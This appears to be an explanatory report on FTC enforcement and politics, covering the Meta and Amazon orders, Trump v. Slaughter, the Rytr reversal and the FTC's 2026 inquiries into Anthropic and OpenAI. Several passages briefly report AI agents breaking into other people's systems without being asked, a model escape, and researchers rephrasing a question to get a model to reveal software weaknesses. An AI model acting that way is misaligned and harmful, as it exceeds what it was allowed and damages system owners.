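A federal court approved the FTC's privacy settlement with Facebook in April 2020, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. Three years later, in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the agency proposed stricter terms and asked the company, by then renamed Meta, to explain why the commissioners shouldn't impose them. The FTC alleged, among other things, failures in how Meta assessed risks, secured data and supervised outside developers, according to the law firm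 Kelley Drye (2023). It also accused Meta of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, whose technical faults had let some children talk to people their parents hadn't approved.

The new terms would have stopped Meta from making money from data about users under 18. They would also have barred it from releasing new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme complied with the order. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* called the proposal "extraordinary". Even Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for it, questioned whether the limits on minors' data were closely enough related to the earlier violations.

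Meta argued that the FTC couldn't "unilaterally rewrite" a settlement that a judge had approved, according to ThePrint. It has pursued the argument in several places:

- It asked Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement, to stop the agency. Kelly decided that he had no continuing authority over the FTC's part of the deal.
- It filed a separate lawsuit claiming that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional. In March 2024 an appeals court refused to halt the agency's work during the case and said none of Meta's five claims was likely to succeed, according to Fortune (2024). A judge paused that lawsuit in June 2025, as Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al* records.
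- It also answered the FTC directly, in a filing by Meta (2024) that ran to 179 pages.

In January 2025 the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* rejected Meta's objection and concluded that the commissioners could modify the order. The commissioners, including Ferguson, who was about to become chairman, also rejected Meta's argument that the proceeding was an illegal attempt to enforce the order. Ferguson wrote that changing an order isn't the same as enforcing it, because the change doesn't compel a company to obey the existing terms.

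That May, the appeals court held that Kelly could consider Meta's challenge after all, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* and Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Meta then renewed its request to stop the FTC. The government opposed the request in April 2026, arguing that Meta knew when it signed the settlement that the law let the agency modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Meta's lawyer was still arguing in November that only the court had authority over the settlement, according to Law360.

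There seems to have been no ruling by early December 2026. The 2020 order remains in force, but the FTC hasn't imposed any of the stricter terms it proposed more than three and a half years earlier. This suggests the agency may struggle to keep an AI company's order up to date as models change, at least if the company resists.

### Amazon's payments under specific laws

In May 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over Alexa, its voice assistant. The government alleged that the company broke COPPA by keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon said it kept recordings to improve Alexa's speech recognition, among other reasons. The settlement required Amazon to delete certain data and barred it from using that data to train its algorithms.

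The Alexa case is the closest of the nine to a case about training a chatbot. The FTC argued that even a real technical use for children's conversations doesn't justify a company keeping them forever.

The case over Amazon Prime was much larger. The FTC began investigating in March 2021 and sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had signed up millions of people for Prime without their informed consent. Amazon staff reportedly called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Days before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) by taking customers' payment details before disclosing all the terms.

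Amazon settled on the trial's third day without admitting wrongdoing. It had to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund customers $1.5 billion. It also had to offer a clear button for declining Prime and a simple way to cancel.

The FTC's $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon shows that the agency can win large sums without an earlier order against the company if it has a suitable statute, strong evidence and a willingness to go to trial. A chatbot company with millions of subscribers could face a similar case over billing.

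### What came of the FTC's studies?

Studies under Section 6(b) have mostly led to reports, sometimes only after several years. In December 2020 the FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Staff published their report in September 2024.

FTC staff found that the companies collected large amounts of data about users and even people without accounts. Some didn't delete all of a user's data when asked. Several treated teenagers much like adults, and some said they had no users under 13 because they didn't let children that young open accounts. The staff recommended a federal privacy law and stronger protection for teenagers, but these recommendations aren't binding.

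The study of AI partnerships, which covered Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, was faster. Staff reported on 17 January 2025, less than a year after the FTC sent orders to the five companies. The three investors had received shares of revenue and some rights to be consulted or to limit what the AI companies did. The AI companies had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud computing services.

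Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers and for competitors to get computing power. They also thought the investors might learn sensitive business information. But they didn't conclude that the partnerships were illegal, and the FTC doesn't appear to have sued any of the five companies over them.

An FTC study can come shortly before a lawsuit. In July 2024 staff published interim findings on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage prescription drug coverage for insurers and employers. In September the FTC sued the three largest over insulin prices. The timing doesn't prove that staff based the case on the companies' answers to the study.

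These examples suggest a wide range of publication dates for the 2025 chatbot study. If it had taken as long as the study of AI partnerships, the report would have appeared by September 2026. At the pace of the social media study, it would appear in June 2029, when many of the teenagers whose chatbot use it describes will be adults.

### Do orders change what companies do?

Repeat cases are the most obvious evidence that orders often fail. The FTC accused Google of breaking its order within a year of issuing it. Facebook allegedly began breaking its order within months and continued for years. Twitter misused people's security details for six years while under an order. TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, settled a children's privacy case for $5.7 million in 2019, and the government sued TikTok over similar conduct in 2024.

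However, these cases can't show how the companies would have behaved without an order. The FTC also watches companies under orders more closely, so it is more likely to catch them breaking the rules. Microsoft is a partial counterexample. The agency doesn't appear to have accused it of breaking the Passport order in 20 years, though Microsoft paid $20 million in 2023 to settle separate claims about children's data on its Xbox games service.

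Critics have long complained that the assessments required by FTC orders are weaker than audits, because the company chooses and pays the assessor, who may rely on what managers say. In 2017, for example, the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that period, Facebook had learned that the developer of a quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica.

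In its 2019 settlement with Facebook, the FTC tried to prevent the company's privacy assessor from relying mainly on management's word. The assessor must gather and test its own evidence and report to the board's privacy committee every quarter. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. These terms would be just as important for an AI company, since an assessor that only read the company's written testing policy might never discover that a test system was online.

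**The size of the payments.** Most payments have been small beside the companies' revenue. The table compares each one with the company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year:

| Payment | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google, $22.5 million | 0.06% | About 5 hours |
| Facebook, $5 billion | 9% | About 33 days |
| Twitter, $150 million | 3% | About 11 days |
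| Amazon Alexa, $25 million | 0.005% | About 26 minutes |
| Amazon Prime, $2.5 billion | 0.4% | About 34 hours |

Because the table compares the payments with revenue rather than profit, it understates their financial effect. Facebook's penalty was more than a fifth of its 2018 profit. But its share price rose when news of the expected amount came out, which suggests that investors had feared something worse.

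States have recently won much more than the FTC. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users, in a case that also grew out of Cambridge Analytica. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, ABC News reports, so the judgment is roughly $580 per violation. The total is five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country, but Meta says it will appeal and it may end up paying less. A federal judge also approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states over claims that the company hid social media's harms to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. An AI company might therefore face a greater financial risk from the states that are suing OpenAI than from the FTC.

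The best argument for an FTC order is that it gives the agency something to enforce. Without the 2012 order, the FTC could not have sought a civil penalty for Facebook's later deceptions about privacy. An order can also require safeguards that no general law does, such as a review before each new product is released.

Companies' efforts to escape their orders suggest that the duties have some effect. TikTok's $400 million settlement, for example, includes $100 million that it owes only if a court ends the 2019 Musical.ly order. According to Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, that order required the company to remove videos by children under 13 and destroy improperly collected data, unless parents consented. She notes that the extra $100 million is about 17 times the original penalty. Some of the order's reporting and record-keeping duties were due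 to last only until 2029.

The government supported ending the order because TikTok had changed its ownership, management and privacy practices. Judge George Wu wasn't persuaded, writing that without more detail he couldn't tell whether there was a "durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). On 21 September he refused to end the order merely at the Justice Department's request (Law360, *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes this as a rejection of the whole $400 million deal, while Shepardson's earlier report had suggested that the judge might reject only the part about the order. How much TikTok will finally pay is therefore uncertain.

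X Corp., formerly Twitter, has asked the FTC to cancel its 2022 order against the company or end it at the close of 2026. X filed the petition on 15 May, according to Budington's *EFF and Allies* (2026). By the FTC's summary, X argues that everyone responsible for the old failures has left, that it has since built an excellent privacy programme, and that the order costs it millions of dollars for protections other laws already require. In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside*, X also stresses that it has been under FTC orders since 2011.

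Twelve states led by Iowa back X's petition, while privacy groups oppose it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). In *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, a summary of Kelley Drye's comment to the agency, Villafranco (2026) criticizes the FTC for imposing 20-year orders by default for decades without seriously reconsidering whether they need to last that long.

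The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) replies that X hasn't met the legal standard for ending an order. Budington argues that a company shouldn't escape its duties by changing its name. Also, Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter five months after the 2022 order, so he could have taken the order's cost into account.

X's complaint about cost shows that the order is a burden, but not that it protects anyone. The money might pay for better security or mostly for lawyers and paperwork. To tell the difference, the FTC would need evidence such as how many privacy problems the required reviews caught before a product reached users. The agency doesn't appear to have ruled on the petition as of early December 2026.

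## How far does politics shape the FTC's scrutiny of AI companies?

Presidential politics strongly affects which AI cases the FTC pursues. President Trump's AI plan led the agency to cancel an order against an AI company, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he can fire any commissioner who resists him. It is much harder to show that the FTC picked a particular company for political reasons. Anthropic has reason to suspect this, since it has fought with two federal departments and the President has mocked its chief executive. But OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day as Anthropic, and both companies have disclosed that their models broke into other people's systems.

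### Why the President can fire commissioners

Congress protected FTC commissioners from the White House by allowing a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any of these reasons, and in 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor*. The justices thought the FTC's work was closer to that of a legislature or a court than to the President's job of carrying out the law.

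When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, and in March Trump fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), but didn't accuse them of doing anything wrong.

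Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, but the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold and on 29 June 2026 decided against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the limit on firing FTC commissioners violates the Constitution's separation of powers. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. In his view, FTC commissioners use it when they make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies. The Court overruled anything that remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, though on the same day it kept similar protections for governors of the Federal Reserve.

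Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly, and that agencies independent of the President often answer to Congress instead. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that agencies whose members the President can fire at will could be "turned against political enemies" and used to do favours for allies. She pointed out that a president can get around the limit on how many seats one party can hold by firing all the other party's members. But she acknowledged that the FTC's priorities had always shifted from one administration to the next, so the agency was never completely independent.

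The FTC's only commissioners are now two Republicans, Ferguson and Meador. Melissa Holyoak had left by December 2025, when Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) described Ferguson and Meador as the only members. Mufarrige, Trump's nominee, would be the third if the Senate confirms him.

Congress could still limit the President's influence in other ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). For example, it could take back some of the agency's powers or require a minimum number of commissioners for a decision. If that minimum were three, the present commission couldn't act.

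The ruling doesn't change what the FTC must prove against an AI company, and judges still decide contested cases in court. But a president could now fire a commissioner for refusing to drop an investigation of a company whose chief executive he liked. The old rule protected commissioners from being fired for such a refusal. Nothing public shows that Trump has given such an order about OpenAI or Anthropic.

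The FTC's leaders described their work in political terms even before the ruling. In its April 2026 testimony, the FTC called itself the "Trump-Vance FTC" and the "tip of the spear" for some of the administration's priorities, though it said it doesn't choose which laws to enforce. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the President had asked him to help with the government's wider work against fraud, and that he considered this part of his job as chairman.

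The commission now has no Democrats who could object publicly, so outsiders have also lost a source of information. The public learned of the disputes over Snap's chatbot and the writing tool Rytr largely because Ferguson, then in the minority, published his objections.

### The AI Action Plan and Rytr

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the commissioners set aside an order against Rytr that was barely a year old. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

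In September 2024 the FTC, which then had a Democratic majority, accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, and of unfairly offering a tool that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. According to the complaint, some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials.

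The case was one of five in which the FTC said companies had used AI to "supercharge" deceptive or unfair conduct, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. A practical argument for going after the supplier is that an honest reviewer doesn't need a thousand reviews of the same product. And if the FTC waits for fake reviews to appear online, it has to chase many small sellers after shoppers have already read them.

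Ferguson and Meador rejected both charges. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they named three situations in which a supplier can be responsible for a customer's deception:

- It gives sellers misleading marketing material to use on consumers.
- Its product is deceptive by nature.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners concluded that none of these fitted Rytr. The tool could also write an honest first draft for someone to edit, and the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review. Without a published review, they saw no evidence of the substantial injury that an unfairness case needs. They repeated Ferguson's argument from his original dissent that the theory would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

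The lack of evidence that anyone had published a fake review was a serious weakness in the 2024 case. The pencil comparison is less convincing, because a pencil maker can't see what its customers write, while Rytr's records showed how many reviews each user had produced. Those records might have given the company reason to suspect fraud. But Rytr agreed to the reversal, so nobody argued for keeping the order.

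Ferguson published his objections in September 2024, before Trump won the election, so he can't have invented them to please the White House. The AI Action Plan gave him a reason to reopen a closed case, and changes in the commission's membership gave him the votes to do so.

Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. But the commissioners also promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and cited the DoNotPay case as an example.

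### The harder line of autumn 2026

Less than ten months after the Rytr decision, the FTC was demanding documents from the two best-known AI developers, and its chairman also had a role overseeing the industry. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after he met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

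Ferguson and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would head Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists two more leaders and notes that the force has no statutory authority. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

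The force can't fine companies or compel them to answer questions, because Congress gave it no powers. But Ferguson, who leads it, also runs the FTC, which can send compulsory demands. When the force told AI companies in October to report incidents immediately, any company that obeyed took the risk that the FTC might later use the incident against it, though it isn't clear whether the force passes such reports to FTC staff. If a company stayed silent, the FTC might later find the incident in the company's files.

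The administration's two approaches conflict less than they appear to. Ferguson objected to punishing Rytr for what its customers might do, whereas the 2026 incidents involved AI agents that broke into systems without being asked. The harder line also partly reflects new events, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after the Rytr decision. The FTC's July 2026 proposal on political bias in chatbots is better evidence of White House influence, because Trump ordered the agency to write it.

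### Has the government singled out Anthropic?

Anthropic's conflict with the administration began well before the FTC's demands. The government blacklisted the company on national security grounds in March 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a second clash in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever".

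Media reports traced the Commerce Department's action to researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells rival models. The researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal software weaknesses by rephrasing a question. Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses without any rephrasing, and dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal. If Anthropic and the executives were right, the government restricted one company's products for an ability its competitors' products shared.

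In September Trump sarcastically called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "perfect little angel" on social media. The following month, according to Stanciuc, Anthropic told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from "influential political figures". It warned that it might face investigations, selective use of the rules, worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas, and enforcement that similar companies did not face.

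The FTC has named only Anthropic in confirming its October demands for testimony. That publicity can hurt a company that is trying to sell shares, but it proves little about the FTC's motive.

The FTC's treatment of other companies weakens the claim of a political motive. *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a document demand similar to Anthropic's, that people at other AI companies also have to testify, and that the FTC says it will send demands to more organisations. An agency with no political motive would also have good reason to ask about the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed.

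The Pentagon and Commerce Department disputes are therefore better evidence than the FTC's investigation that some officials are hostile towards Anthropic, but they don't show why FTC staff wrote their demands.

Unequal treatment could still appear later. The FTC could find similar failures at both companies, then sue Anthropic but close its file on OpenAI with a letter. Or it could turn out to have asked both companies for test logs but only one for its emails with senators. Outsiders can't compare the demands yet because the FTC hasn't published them.

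Even clear differences in treatment might be legal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court repeated that the executive branch may decide "how aggressively to pursue legal actions". A company needs to show that the government treated it worse for an illegal reason, such as retaliation for speech.

### The Media Matters case

The most relevant retaliation claim against the FTC involves Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors the media. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on X, the social media platform, had appeared next to antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri also demanded the group's records. By late 2024, federal courts had blocked both states' demands as probable retaliation.

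On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent its own demand to Media Matters, saying it was investigating whether advertisers had illegally colluded to boycott platforms. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the 16-page demand covered 20 categories of material, including the group's methods for evaluating news sources, its budgets and its communications with other organisations.

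Media Matters sued in June. On 15 August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the FTC from enforcing the demand while the lawsuit continued. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that she called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". The FTC appealed and asked for permission to enforce the demand in the meantime. On 23 October the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused by two votes to one.

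The recipient of an FTC demand must normally wait to challenge it until the agency asks a court to enforce it. The appeals judges let Media Matters sue earlier because they accepted that the demand was already damaging the group's speech. Partners had stopped talking to it, and its editors had held back from reporting on the FTC's conditions for an advertising merger. The FTC might never have gone to court, so the damage could have continued indefinitely without Media Matters getting a chance to challenge the demand. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, says it is "almost unheard of" for a judge to block an agency's demand before the agency has gone to court.

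The judges then looked for a connection between the article and the demand. They relied mainly on four kinds of evidence:

- The demand followed 18 months of lawsuits and state investigations over the same article.
- It asked for editorial material and didn't say what law the group might have broken.
- Ferguson had promised to take on the "radical left" and investigate advertising boycotts while he was seeking the chairmanship.
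- He had hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters, one of whom called it "scum of the earth".

Judge Justin Walker dissented, objecting that the article was a year and a half old and didn't mention the FTC, and that no decision-maker at the agency had said anything about Media Matters before the investigation. The FTC had also sent 16 similar demands to other organisations. The majority replied that the agency hadn't shown those demands were equally broad.

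The appeals court never made a final ruling. In April 2026 the FTC settled with three advertising agencies, said this had resolved the matter and withdrew its demand to Media Matters. Media Matters dropped its lawsuit on 4 May after the FTC promised never to send it a "substantially similar" demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two organisations that rate news websites and had sued the FTC.

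### What an AI company would have to show

A company that accuses the FTC of retaliation has to prove three things. The table compares Media Matters' evidence with what Anthropic might be able to offer:

| What the company must show | What Media Matters had | How Anthropic might do |
|---|---|---|
| The Constitution protects what it said or did. | A news article, which the FTC agreed was protected | Well. Its public statements on AI policy are protected speech. |
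| The government's response would deter an ordinary speaker in its position. | Sworn statements about lost partners and stories it didn't publish | Less well. It told investors that it expects to continue its political advocacy. |
| The speech caused the government's response. | Hostile remarks by Ferguson and his staff, and a demand for editorial files | Poorly, on the public evidence. The safety incidents offer another explanation. |

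The third requirement is usually the hardest to meet. Courts start by presuming that officials acted in good faith. Even if Anthropic proved that someone at the FTC wanted to punish it, the agency could still win by showing that it would have sent the demand anyway. The FTC didn't make that argument in the Media Matters appeal, but the argument would have a good chance of succeeding against a company whose models had broken into other people's computers.

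Anthropic would therefore need evidence about the FTC itself. An insulting post by the President or a boast by Hegseth might help, because the D.C. Circuit was willing to consider remarks by people who weren't commissioners. But the company would have to connect those remarks to the decision to send the demand. *Trump v. Slaughter* may make that connection easier to argue, since the President can now fire a commissioner who ignores his wishes, though it doesn't prove that he expressed any wishes about Anthropic.

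The wording of the demand could also matter. A request for records of a model's escape is obviously connected to consumer protection, while a request for drafts of Amodei's essays on regulation would look much more like punishment for his opinions. None of the four categories Curi's source described concerns lobbying or political views.

FTC staff also have to state the conduct and the law they are investigating. In the Media Matters case, they attached only a general resolution covering every law the agency enforces, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that this was enough. The FTC's 2023 resolution on AI is narrower, but a company might have a similar objection if staff relied on it alone.

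Timing could be another obstacle, because Anthropic would have to show that the demand was already harming its speech or wait for the FTC to go to court. A Supreme Court decision in spring 2026 may have made early challenges easier. Dreid (2026) reports in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that the Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, and that Media Matters thought the reasoning also supported its own early lawsuit.

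A successful retaliation claim would give an AI company only limited protection. A judge could block the FTC's demand for information, but the agency might send a narrower one about the same incident, and the states could continue their own investigations. If Anthropic had misled customers about its safety tests, its claims would still be false even if it proved that the FTC disliked its politics.
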